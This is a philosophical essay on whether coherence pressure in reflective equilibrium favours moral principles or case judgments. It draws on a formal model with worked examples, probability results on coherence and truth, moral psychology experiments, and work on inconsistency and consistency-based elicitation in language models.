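People who return to an unresolved conflict usually want their commitments to support one another, not just to be consistent. Principles are good at providing this support because one principle can account for many case judgments. Coherence pressure might therefore lead people to keep their principles and give up the judgments that don't fit. Critics such as Brandt suspected instead that reflective equilibrium leaves people close to where they began. This disagreement was hard to settle while both sides relied on impressions of an informal method. Since 2021 philosophers have had a formal version whose results they can calculate.

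### The model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, begin with a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences about a topic and their negations. A fixed set of valid arguments records which sentences follow from which others. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. Their theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool that serve as principles. At any moment the person has one set of commitments and one theory, and the two may conflict.

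Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, rate how good such a combination is. *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one.

- **Account** measures how well the theory agrees with the commitments. Add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't entail, and 0.3 for every consequence of the theory on which the person has no view. Divide the sum by *N*, square it and subtract the result from 1.
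- **Systematicity** rewards theories that derive a lot from a little. Take the number of principles minus one, divide it by the number of sentences that follow from the theory (including the principles themselves), square it and subtract it from 1.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of the starting point survives. Count the initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, divide by *N*, square it and subtract it from 1. New commitments cost nothing.

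The achievement function multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the three results. The weights, which add up to 1, determine how much account a person would give up for a simpler theory, or how many starting judgments they would give up for better agreement.

The person then alternates between choosing the theory that scores highest given their current commitments and choosing the commitments that score highest given that theory. They stop when neither step changes anything. If several options tie for the best score, they keep the current one if it is among them and otherwise choose at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends and never lowers the score.

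Faithfulness makes no difference under the first rule, because changing the theory doesn't change the commitments. The choice of a principle therefore depends on how account compares with systematicity. Under the second rule, systematicity makes no difference because changing the commitments doesn't change the theory, so the choice to give up a judgment depends on how account compares with faithfulness.

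### A principle against one verdict

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a small pool. Suppose a person accepts four verdicts:

- V1: One may turn the runaway trolley away from five people and towards one.
- V2: One may send the only lifeboat to five people instead of one.
- V3: A hospital may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a little of it instead of to one who needs it all.
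- V4: A doctor may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs.

They have no view yet on the principle P, that one may always do whatever saves the most lives. P entails V1, V2, V3 and the denial of V4, so V4 entails that P is false. The pool has five sentences and their negations, so *N* is 5.

Only two theories are serious candidates, because for each of the others, one of these two does at least as well on both account and systematicity. The first consists of P alone. It contradicts V4 and entails P itself, on which the person has no view, so its misfit is 1.3. Its account is 1 − (1.3/5)², or 0.932, and its systematicity is 1. The second theory lists the four verdicts. Its only misfit is the 0.3 for entailing that P is false, so its account is 0.996. It uses four principles to entail five sentences, so its systematicity is 1 − (3/5)², or 0.64.

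Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples. With these weights, P scores 0.876 and the list 0.701, leaving out faithfulness, which is the same for both. P scores higher as long as the weight on systematicity is more than about 0.18 times the weight on account.

After adopting P as their theory, the person revises their commitments. Accepting P doesn't lower faithfulness, since they had no view on it. If they also reverse V4, account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 0.96. If they keep V4, account is 0.96 and faithfulness stays at 1. They should therefore reverse V4 if account has more weight than faithfulness, and keep it if faithfulness has more. If they had chosen the list as their theory in the first step, they would have kept all four verdicts and rejected P.

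| Weight on account | Weight on systematicity | Weight on faithfulness | Where the rules lead | Highest-scoring combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Accept P, reverse V4 | The same |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Accept P, keep V4 | The same |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Reject P, keep V4 | Accept P, reverse V4 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | Reject P, keep V4 | The same |

The second row leaves the person with a contradiction, because the weights make keeping two inconsistent commitments preferable to giving one up. Beisbart and colleagues don't count this as a reflective equilibrium, since they also require the theory to be consistent with the commitments.

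In the third row, the two-step procedure misses the best result. Accepting P and reversing V4 would score 0.988 overall, compared with 0.964 for rejecting P. But the person has to choose a theory while still holding V4, when the list scores higher, 0.662 to 0.659. After that, neither rule can improve the score by itself.

### What the example takes for granted

These results assume that the person began with no view on P. If they had accepted P from the start along with the four verdicts, no choice of positive weights would lead them to reject it. Their commitments would be inconsistent, so no theory could agree with all of them. P would disagree with just one, which is the best any theory could do, and it has the maximum systematicity. The person would then either reverse V4 or keep both V4 and P. The same five sentences can therefore lead to different revisions depending on whether the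 person had thought of the principle before the conflict came up.

The outcome also depends on which principles are in the pool. Suppose we add the principle "one may always do whatever saves the most lives, except by killing a patient for his organs". This entails V1 to V4 and the denial of P. A person who adopts it as their only principle, and accepts what follows, gets the maximum score of 1 whatever the weights are. The exception is clearly ad hoc, but this doesn't affect the score, because the model treats each principle as a single sentence, however complicated it is. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool. That is sensible, but whoever draws up the pool then has to decide which exceptions are reasonable before the calculation starts.

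A further bias comes from the formula for systematicity. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, a doctoral thesis on the model, points out that a theory with a single principle always gets the maximum score, however little follows from it. A theory containing only V1 gets 1, although nothing else in the pool follows from it. He suggests measuring and weighting a theory's simplicity and scope separately. This would correct the fault, but it wouldn't save V4 in the example, since P is both simple and broad.

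Freivogel also proves that if faithfulness has no weight, every highest-scoring combination consists of a single principle and exactly what follows from it. In the example, P with its consequences would get full marks. V4 with its one consequence, that P is false, would too, even though that combination includes no view on trolleys, lifeboats or drugs. So faithfulness needs some weight to connect the result to what the person first thought.

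### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tried their rules on a pool of seven sentences, two of which were rival principles. The first principle entails sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6. The second entails 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. In one run, the person began with the second principle and sentences 3, 4 and 5, which is inconsistent because the second principle rules out 4. They ended up rejecting that principle and accepting the first. The case judgments outweighed a principle, but a rival principle supported them. In another run, the person began with sentences 3 to 7, which fit the two principles equally well, and the result depended on a random choice between tied options.

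Beisbart and colleagues then ran the procedure from 500 random starting points with the same weights. In 95% of the runs it reached a highest-scoring combination, and in 75% of those the theory entailed all the person's commitments and nothing else. When they instead kept the four original starting points and varied the weights at random 500 times, the two figures were 88% and 65%.

Freivogel's poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tested Brandt's suspicion by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles from which the initial commitments follow, then makes the commitments match it exactly. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. Freivogel ran 11,250 set-ups, combining 225 sets of arguments, 25 starting points and two choices of weights. He compared how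 far the commitments moved, how often inconsistencies remained and how simple the resulting theories were.

With some weights the model did significantly better than the conservative procedures, and the weights that worked well generally favoured account and systematicity. This result is useful but unsurprising, because a person who gives little weight to their starting point will tend to move further from it. Beisbart and colleagues hold that whether the method is too conservative depends on the weights, so a critic who thinks it is and a defender who thinks it isn't could both be right about the weights they have in mind.

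A larger assessment gives even less reason to generalise. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated four versions of the model, including the original, under a wide range of conditions. They found that the results depended crucially on details such as the size of the pool and the weights, and could not say which version performs best overall. Anyone choosing a version has to consider the situation in which they will use it.

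*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) also uses simulations to test whether different people would end up agreeing. In the model, agreement increases, but not everyone reaches the same result. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several justified views, but not just any view. That seems a fair reading, although the model can't show whether the people who agree share a bias.

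In all these studies, doing better means meeting a standard set by the model: a higher score, fewer contradictions, a simpler theory, a greater distance from the start or more agreement. None of the simulations includes a list of true moral claims to check the results against, so a run that removes a sound judgment about killing patients counts as a success if the remaining commitments fit the theory. This needn't trouble supporters of reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, argue that the most defensible version aims at a kind of justification suited to understanding a subject. But someone deciding whether to give up V4 would also want to know whether V4 is true.

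Applying the method to a dispute can be informative without settling that question. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the Trolley with Reflective Equilibrium*, used it to reconstruct a paper in which Thomson argued that a bystander must not turn the trolley from five workmen onto one. Rechnitzer found that Thomson could defend changing one of her commitments, but that the resulting position was not yet a justified equilibrium. The method therefore constrained her argument and showed where it needed more work.

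### Counting changes favours the verdicts

The model's illustrative weights favour principles, but the rule of changing as few commitments as possible favours case judgments, because giving up one principle changes fewer commitments than giving up many verdicts.

Suppose a person accepts P, the three verdicts that follow from it and six that it rules out. V4 is one of the six. Others might be that one may not push the stranger off the footbridge, and that one may not convict an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The person can restore consistency by giving up either P or all six verdicts. Counting the changes favours giving up P, and favours it more strongly with every similar case they consider.

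With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, the formal model gives nearly the opposite result. P contradicts six of the ten commitments, so its account is only 0.64, but its perfect systematicity still puts it ahead of every alternative. The person keeps P and reverses five of the six verdicts. The model squares its penalties, so a single remaining mismatch lowers the score only slightly, while each further departure from the starting point lowers it more than the last. The person therefore keeps one of the six verdicts, chosen at random.

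Neither recommendation is good in every case. A person who counts changes may keep a set of related prejudices by giving up the one principle that conflicts with them. The believer in slavery, for example, would drop the belief that nobody may own another person. Following the model with these weights may lead a person to reverse a set of related sound judgments to keep a simple principle that fits only three cases.

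The count also depends on how the person writes down their commitments. When (b) conflicts with (c), the person has to give up one commitment either way, so counting doesn't settle which to give up. But instead of (b), they could list fifty appeals for money that they have ignored, each with the verdict that ignoring it was not seriously wrong. Giving up (c) would then take one change, and giving up the verdicts would take fifty. Counting now strongly favours keeping their money, even though they have learned nothing about famine relief and their view of it is the same.

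A fair count would need a rule for when two judgments count as one. The rule might treat verdicts as a single commitment if the person accepts them for the same reason, which would turn the fifty refusals back into one commitment. But it might then merge the six verdicts against P, if they all rest on the idea that one may not use a person as a means. People will disagree about whether they do, as Thomson, Kamm and Richardson disagreed about the loop case.

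There are other ways to measure a change. If losing a commitment counts for more when it settles more questions, as Gärdenfors's ranking suggests, then giving up P is a large loss, because it leaves the person with no answer to many cases they haven't yet considered. If we instead count how many answers change, including answers to those future cases, keeping P may be the larger change. A person could also weight each commitment by their confidence in it. Faithfulness in the formal model uses none of these measures. It counts a lost principle the same as a lost verdict, and a firm conviction the same as a passing thought. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that people are more committed to some things than to others, and say they left such weights out to keep the model simple.

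### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

Choosing between these approaches would be easier if the more coherent result were also more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it often isn't. They imagined a detective who has strong evidence that a man named Dunnit committed a murder, but also a credible witness who says Dunnit was two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness saw. The detective's beliefs now fit together much better, but there are more of them, and adding beliefs to a set can't make the whole set more likely to be true.

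The same thing happens when a person adopts a principle to organise their verdicts. Suppose there is a 0.80 chance that V1, V2 and V3 are all right, and a 0.50 chance that P is. Since P entails the three verdicts, the chance that all four commitments are right is 0.50. Adopting P makes the person's views more coherent, because three separate judgments now follow from one idea, but it lowers the chance that the person has made no mistake from 0.80 to 0.50.

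Trenton Merricks replied that the coherence theory of justification concerns each belief separately, so it doesn't matter that the whole set becomes less probable. This is a good reply, because accepting P doesn't make V1 any less likely to be true, and a person who accepted no general claims would avoid some errors, but only by having no view about most cases. However, the reply doesn't show that coherence makes V1 more likely to be true, which someone would need to know to use coherence as a guide to the truth.

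Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann took up that question in 2003 with a fairer comparison, between groups of claims of the same size. They assumed that each claim comes from its own source, that the sources are independent and equally reliable, and that the groups start with the same chance of being entirely true. They proved that even then, no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of combinations of claims can always identify the group more likely to be true.

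Suppose there are two groups of three claims, and each group has a 0.05 chance of being entirely true. In the first group, there is a 0.20 chance that exactly one claim is false and a 0.75 chance that all three are false. In the second, there is a 0.95 chance that exactly two are false. Suppose also that a separate source affirms each claim, and let *x* be the probability that a source affirms a false claim divided by the probability that it affirms a true one. The chance that all three claims are true becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20*x* + 0.75*x*³) for the first group and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*x*²) for the second.

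| How reliable each source is | *x* | First group entirely true | Second group entirely true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as likely to affirm a truth as a falsehood | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Twice as likely | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Equally likely | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the sources are reliable, three affirmations almost rule out two of the claims being false, so the second group is more likely to be true. When the sources are unreliable, the affirmations do most to reduce the chance that all three claims are false, so the first group is. Whichever group we call more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

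Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005), and pointed out that agreement counts as evidence only if the sources are independent and each has some credibility of its own. The last row of the table illustrates the second condition. If three sources are each as likely to affirm a falsehood as a truth, their agreement does not change the chance that the claim is true. This favours Kauppinen and Hirvelä over Fanselow on whether starting judgments need credibility of their own.

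These proofs leave room for coherence to be useful. Bovens and Hartmann still rank two groups of claims when one does better at every level of reliability, and otherwise leave them unranked. Staffan Angere suggested in 2008 that a measure of coherence could work as a rule of thumb even if it sometimes fails. He compared several measures and found them about equally good when little else is known. But the prior probability that all the claims were true did about as well. This is a modest defence of coherence, and it depends on knowing roughly how probable the claims were to begin with.

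For moral commitments, the sources are a person's own reactions to cases and to general claims. If the six verdicts against P are reliable and independent, the weights should allow them to override P, but if all six come from one bias, it may be right to keep P. The measures of account and systematicity are the same either way, so whether coherence pressure favours theory or intuition depends on the weights and on how change is measured. A person can choose those well only if they already have some idea of how often principles like P and judgments like V4 are wrong.

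## Whether people correct their values or rationalise them

The formal model gives a definite result once someone has fixed the weights, but people don't revise their moral views by formula. Psychologists and philosophers have confronted people with conflicts between their commitments and recorded what changed. In some experiments people weakened a principle to fit a verdict, and in others they moved one verdict closer to another. People also kept a conclusion but changed their reasons for it. Any of these changes could be a correction or a rationalisation.

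### When the principle changes

Almost everyone condemns a doctor who kills a healthy patient for his organs, yet many people accept a principle that seems to require it. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, recruited 195 people online and asked them to judge a series of short stories. The series ended with the transplant case for one group and with a story that raised no moral question for a control group. Everyone then rated their agreement with several statements on a slider. One was that, when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible, which is close to P in the formal model's example.

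The transplant group agreed with this statement less than the control group did, by about 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). About six hours later, 67 participants rated it again without rereading the transplant story, and the difference was still about 0.6. A passing mood, or a wish to look consistent to the experimenters, would probably have faded by then. Only a third of the participants returned, but their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who dropped out.

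With its illustrative weights, the formal model keeps P and reverses the verdict on the transplant. These participants moved the other way and rated the principle lower, though a lower rating on a slider is not the same as rejecting it. Some may simply have learned that the "whatever means necessary" they had agreed to included cutting up a patient. But people would have reacted to the story the same way even if the principle were true and the verdict on the doctor mistaken, so the experiment would have had the same result.

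Horne and colleagues contrast their result with older research on the death penalty, in which people who saw evidence against their view often interpreted it as support and became more extreme. They suggest that a conflict among a person's own beliefs is harder to explain away than evidence from outside. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the two kinds of conflict in their experiment.

Philosophers ought to be better at this, since they spend years comparing principles with cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of familiar cases in different orders. One pair involved turning a trolley with a switch (Switch) and pushing a stranger off a footbridge (Push). People who saw Push first tended to condemn both acts, while those who saw Switch first tended to accept turning the trolley but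 still condemn pushing.

At the end, the philosophers said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that 62% of those who saw Switch first answered "worse", which amounts to endorsing double effect, against 46% of those who saw Push first. Some philosophers had also compared a pair of cases about moral luck, in which the same reckless act turns out harmless or fatal. Of these, 70% endorsed double effect when both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference, and 28% did when both came in the opposite order. By then every philosopher had read every case, so the two groups had the same information.

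The finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the principle of double effect has not held up well. For a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second.

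| Philosophers who endorsed double effect | Order that makes the cases look different | Order that makes them look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, one pair of cases | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, two pairs | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, two pairs, PhDs who work on ethics | 62% | 29% |
| Follow-up, one pair | 59% | 62% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The follow-up's margin of error runs from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 in the expected one, which excludes the original gap of 16. But the two questionnaires differed. The later one had no cases about moral luck, included puzzles about disasters, and asked half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were both unfamiliar with this kind of research and tested in conditions close to the original, which is too few to settle whether the first result was real. The order of cases seems able to affect which principle philosophers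 endorse, but the size of the 2012 gaps seems unreliable.

### When the verdict changes

The evidence that verdicts change is much stronger. In the follow-up, participants rated two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always Switch, and the other was either Push or a version called Drop, in which pulling a lever drops a person through a trap door into the trolley's path.

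| Average rating | When seen first | When seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Philosophers shifted about as much as the other academics. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would answer if the case were described differently, and they had to wait fifteen seconds before responding. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. They were also less likely to rate the two cases the same (39% against 54% of the others), so reflection seems to have helped people tell the cases apart without reducing the effect of order.

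Professors who specialise in ethics did no better, with 26% rating the pair the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figure rose only from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be chance. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that defenders of philosophical method had replied to earlier experiments that instability among untrained people tells us little about experts. These results weaken that reply. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, still defends the usual method, arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how a person considers them. That is a reasonable point about a questionnaire that takes a few minutes, but it would be stronger if someone showed that slower work removes the effect.

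Seeing another case first moved the rating of Switch by a full point, but Drop by only half a point and Push by 0.3. Brandt's rule of keeping what one is surest of would explain part of this, since the average rating for Push is furthest from the neutral midpoint of 4. But Switch moved twice as much as Drop, even though their ratings were equally far from the midpoint when each case came first.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, offer another explanation of why one judgment often carries over to a second but not the other way round. They explain this by the causal structure of each case and how people evaluate the acts by default, and they tested the theory's predictions in five experiments with dilemmas from different areas of life. We can apply the theory to trolley cases. Pushing the stranger leads to his death, and his death saves the five. People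 who have just condemned this may notice, when they consider Switch, that turning the trolley also leads to a man's death. In the reverse order, approving of turning the trolley gives them no reason to see pushing a man more favourably.

The pond and the famine may be related in the same way. Most people are very firm about (a), while the refusal in (b) looks innocent or callous depending on what they compare it with. Thinking about the pond first should therefore change people's view of (b) more than the reverse order changes their view of (a). Singer asks readers to judge the passer-by at the pond before their own spending. A critic could call that a trick of presentation, but Singer could answer that the pond makes people notice a duty they had overlooked.

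The order of cases may also have influenced philosophers' own views. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Mike Otsuka suggested that philosophers find it permissible to turn the trolley in the loop case partly because Thomson introduced that case next to the ordinary switch case. He had described a similar loop case to undergraduates after the footbridge case and before they had heard of the switch case, and most of those who gave an opinion thought the killing impermissible. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend. A show of hands among students is weak evidence, but Otsuka's suggestion gives another reason not to abandon double effect because of the loop case.

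### When a principle guides the verdict

Principles may still influence people's moral judgments. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, asked 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, about lying, torture, murder and three other kinds of act. For each, they could say that it is never permissible (scored 0), permissible if it does more good than harm (1), or obligatory if it does more good than harm (2). Lombrozo classed people who averaged at least 0.5 as consequentialists, who judge acts largely by results, and the other 140 as deontologists, who judge acts more by rules and rights.

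The participants also rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was to turn a train or to push a man in front of it. One third saw only the first case, one third saw only the second, and the rest saw both before rating either. People with higher consequentialism scores tended to rate both acts as more permissible, but the correlations were weak, ranging from 0.17 to 0.36, and the lowest could have been due to chance.

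The gap between the ratings for turning the train and pushing the man was 2.03 points when different people rated the two acts, and it narrowed to 1.57 when the same people rated both. This change came from the consequentialists. The deontologists gave much the same answers either way, which makes sense if they think the two acts differ in a way that matters.

Someone who judges by results should approve of pushing the man as much as turning the train. The consequentialists did raise their rating for pushing, but they also lowered their rating for turning the train, and only 38% rated the two acts the same. This looks odd if they were only applying their principle, but more sensible if the ratings partly express confidence, since finding a conflict gives a person reason to be less sure of each claim involved.

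Lombrozo suggests that people may form general views by noticing their own verdicts, or that some trait, such as a tendency to trust gut reactions, may produce both. She thinks the second explanation fits less well, because if it were right, comparing the cases should have pushed everyone at least a little towards judging by results. She also suggests that principles can gradually change intuitions. In an earlier study by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people who had become vegetarians for moral reasons gradually came to feel disgust at the thought of eating meat. If so, a person's intuitions can come to agree with a principle because the person has lived by it, and that agreement isn't independent support for the principle.

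### When the reasons change

People can also keep a conclusion and change the reasons they give for it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave participants a paper questionnaire about general moral principles and issues then in the news. A concealed change in the paper reversed some of the statements, so that participants appeared to have taken the opposite position from the one they had just marked. When asked to explain their answers, people defended moral opinions they had never expressed.

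A person who argues for an answer they didn't give shows that they can produce reasons that never persuaded them. They may still have had a real opinion. Many people can see something on both sides of a disputed issue, and someone who trusts the sheet in front of them may conclude that they must have been thinking of the other side. But the mistake can have lasting effects. The Choice Blindness Lab, the Lund University research group behind the questionnaire, reports that people's later preferences shift to match choices they wrongly believe they made.

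People also change their reasons when nobody tricks them. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) gave college students a complicated legal case with arguments on both sides. The students rated their agreement with each argument separately before they knew anything about the case, and again after reaching a verdict. Their second ratings had moved towards supporting the verdict. Changing one piece of information affected the students' verdicts and also their view of arguments that had little or nothing to do with it. The students were very confident, although the case was hard and ambiguous.

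Some of these shifts could be good reasoning, since becoming convinced by one argument may give a person reason to think better of another that bears on the same question. But that wouldn't justify changing their mind about an unrelated point. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a later set of studies using a legal case, found similar shifts when the researchers varied the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof. When participants changed the verdict they preferred, their assessment of the facts changed with it.

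Credences in (a), (b) and (c) that someone estimates after leaning towards an answer may therefore already reflect that answer. The earlier figures of 0.95 for (a), 0.70 for (b) and 0.80 for (c) imply that the person should give up (b). Suppose they would like to keep their money, and before doing the calculation they drift to 0.75 for (b) and 0.65 for (c). The conflict then lowers (b) to 0.53 and (c) to 0.35, so the same method now implies that they should give up (c). Neither shift is big enough for them to notice. Writing the numbers down before thinking about the conflict would prevent this.

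People may also adopt a principle that doesn't explain their reaction. In the follow-up with 1,418 academics, 60% of the non-philosophers who had seen Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. The doctrine treats these cases alike, because in both the person's death is the means of saving the five, but only Push involves shoving someone by hand. Physical contact probably made pushing seem worse, and people then chose a respectable principle to justify the difference. For philosophers the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

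### Whether any of this is moral reasoning

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral reasoning is "usually a post hoc construction, generated after a judgment has been reached". In his experiments, people condemned incest between siblings but could not give a consistent principle to support their judgment. Cushman and Greene (2011) suspected the same of philosophers, whose search for principles that match intuitions about cases may be an extension of the way everyone justifies gut reactions.

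The experiments show, as Haidt argues, that people can produce reasons after making a judgment and believe them. But this doesn't show that reasons never change a judgment, and Haidt says only that they "usually" come afterwards. The responses to the transplant case don't settle the question, because participants lowered their agreement with a principle after reacting strongly to a case, so intuition still came first. Lombrozo's result is harder for Haidt to explain, because people's general views predicted whether comparing two cases would change their verdicts.

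The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described a kind of reasoning that fits her result. A person reacts differently to two cases, finds no difference that matters between them, and changes one reaction to match the other. Singer's pond argument has this form. Campbell and Kumar think that people reason this way in ordinary moral life, and that it can change their feelings as well as what they say. The one-way shift from Push to Switch could be an example. But if people who saw Switch first had reasoned the same way, they should have reached the same final position, and most didn't. Consistency reasoning may explain why people make two verdicts match, but the order in which they see the cases affects whether they try.

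Cushman later defended rationalisation. He argued in 2020 that people often act from instinct, habit or social custom, which can contain useful information they have never put into words. When they invent beliefs and aims that would have made the act reasonable, they turn some of that information into something they can think about and use elsewhere. Huckleberry Finn protects Jim even though he believes it is his duty to turn him in. He would be better off if he then rationalised the act by making up a principle that it is wrong to hand a friend over to a slave-catcher, because that principle would be better than the one he had. A slaveholder who works out a theory to justify how he has always behaved is also rationalising, but he only becomes more entrenched. So the value of rationalisation depends on whether the instincts and customs behind it were good.

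A similar dispute concerns philosophers. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, asked how choosing a principle after the fact differs from finding the principle that underlies one's judgments, which is how McMahan and others think ethics should proceed. Schwitzgebel answered that he doesn't define rationalisation by whether the conclusion is true, since a person may rationalise their way to a truth and defend it well. His evidence was that philosophers' principles shifted with the order of the cases, which they wouldn't accept as a reason. This is a good answer for the philosophers whose principles shifted, but his own follow-up leaves it unclear how many there are.

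### The missing answer key

The experiments show that something influenced people's commitments, but none of them establishes which moral answers are correct. As with the framing experiments, the figures set a minimum on the amount of error, but we can't tell from them who was wrong. When 70% of one group and 28% of the other endorsed double effect, the two groups' error rates averaged at least 49%, whether the doctrine is right or wrong. In the follow-up, 59% and 62% endorsed it, which puts the average at 39.5% or more. The order of the cases made no clear difference there, but the philosophers still disagreed, so many of them must have been wrong.

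An influence that looks irrelevant, such as the order in which people see cases, may also help them notice something relevant. Sam Rickless, another commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, suggested that people who see Switch first mainly notice that they are diverting a threat, while people who see Push first mainly notice that they are acting against someone. Both descriptions of Switch are accurate. Ezio Di Nucci reported there that people stop finding it permissible for a bystander to turn the trolley onto one person after considering a version in which the bystander could sacrifice himself. This is an order effect, but it also resembles an argument, because it may seem unfair to impose a sacrifice on someone else that one wouldn't make oneself. Thomson came to think that the bystander must not turn the trolley. The order may have misled people who see Push first and then condemn turning the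 trolley, or it may have helped them reach her conclusion sooner.

The same uncertainty applies to attempts to remove the influence. Another commenter, Aaron Maltais, proposed telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought the warning might well help, but could also enlarge the effect by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if their answers settled down, those answers might not track the moral truth.

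## How language models settle their own inconsistencies

People's moral judgments can change with the order in which they consider cases, and language models' moral answers can similarly change with the wording of a question. Making a model consistent means changing some of its answers, and the training method largely determines which ones.

### Contradictions under rewording

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three models that anyone can download: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote four stories. In one, a mother with late-stage dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and her child says he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. The others concern a library budget, a hospital that can fund only one of two programmes, and a remorseful employee who is due for dismissal. For each story they wrote nine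 questions, three each appealing to duty, consequences and character, which made 36 prompts and 108 answers across the three models.

AI agents and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, a notation with symbols for what must, may or ought to be so. The researchers compared pairs of answers within the same story and kind of appeal. The duty questions about the mother had the highest conflict rate, with seven of nine pairs conflicting (78%). Across all the stories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

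Some of these conflicts are doubtful. One duty question asks whether it is right to lie to the mother, and another asks whether it is right to tell her the truth. In one answer, Llama made the rightness of the choice depend on motives and consequences, and in another, on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers counted this as a conflict because the two conditions differ in meaning, but both answers could be true. The employee case is a better example of a conflict. Llama allowed in one answer that dismissal may be the only correct option at a company that wants strict adherence to its policies, but said in another that it was crucial to explore alternatives first.

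The models are also small, and each answered each prompt only once, so the rates are weak evidence about larger models. Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that a model must be internally coherent before anyone can align it with a set of values. But a model that always approved of lying to the mother would have a conflict rate of zero, and so would a model that always condemned it.

### Consistency without a direction

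An early method for finding true answers inside a model relied on consistency alone. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses no correct answers. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe, a small formula that turns the model's internal activity into a probability. If the probe gives the "yes" version a probability of *p* and the "no" version a probability of *q*, the training tries to make two quantities small:

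- (*p* − (1 − *q*))², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1.
- The square of the smaller of *p* and *q*, which is zero when the probe rules out one of the answers completely.

A probe for the truth would make both quantities small, but so would many other probes. Suppose a probe detects some yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether they mention a child. If *p* is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and *q* is 1 − *p*, both quantities are zero. They are also zero if we swap *p* and *q* throughout, so the test can't distinguish a set of answers from its opposite.

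Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made the general point in 2023 and demonstrated it in practice. When they attached one of two irrelevant words at random to each question, the method often found a probe that detected the word instead of the answer. Consistency did not favor one feature over another, so a later method would need another way to rank them.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, supplied a ranking. They start with a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict a huge collection of text but has had no training as an assistant, and a list of claims to label true or false. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the labels with the highest score:

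score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the program prompts the model with all the labelled claims but one, takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the missing label, and adds up the results for every claim. The number α sets the weight of this sum relative to the penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both labelled "true". Without the penalty, labelling every claim "true" could score well, since each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

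The search goes as follows:

1. Label a few claims at random (eight often works well) and remove any contradictions among them.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model makes most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another, list every consistent way of labelling the two claims and take the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.
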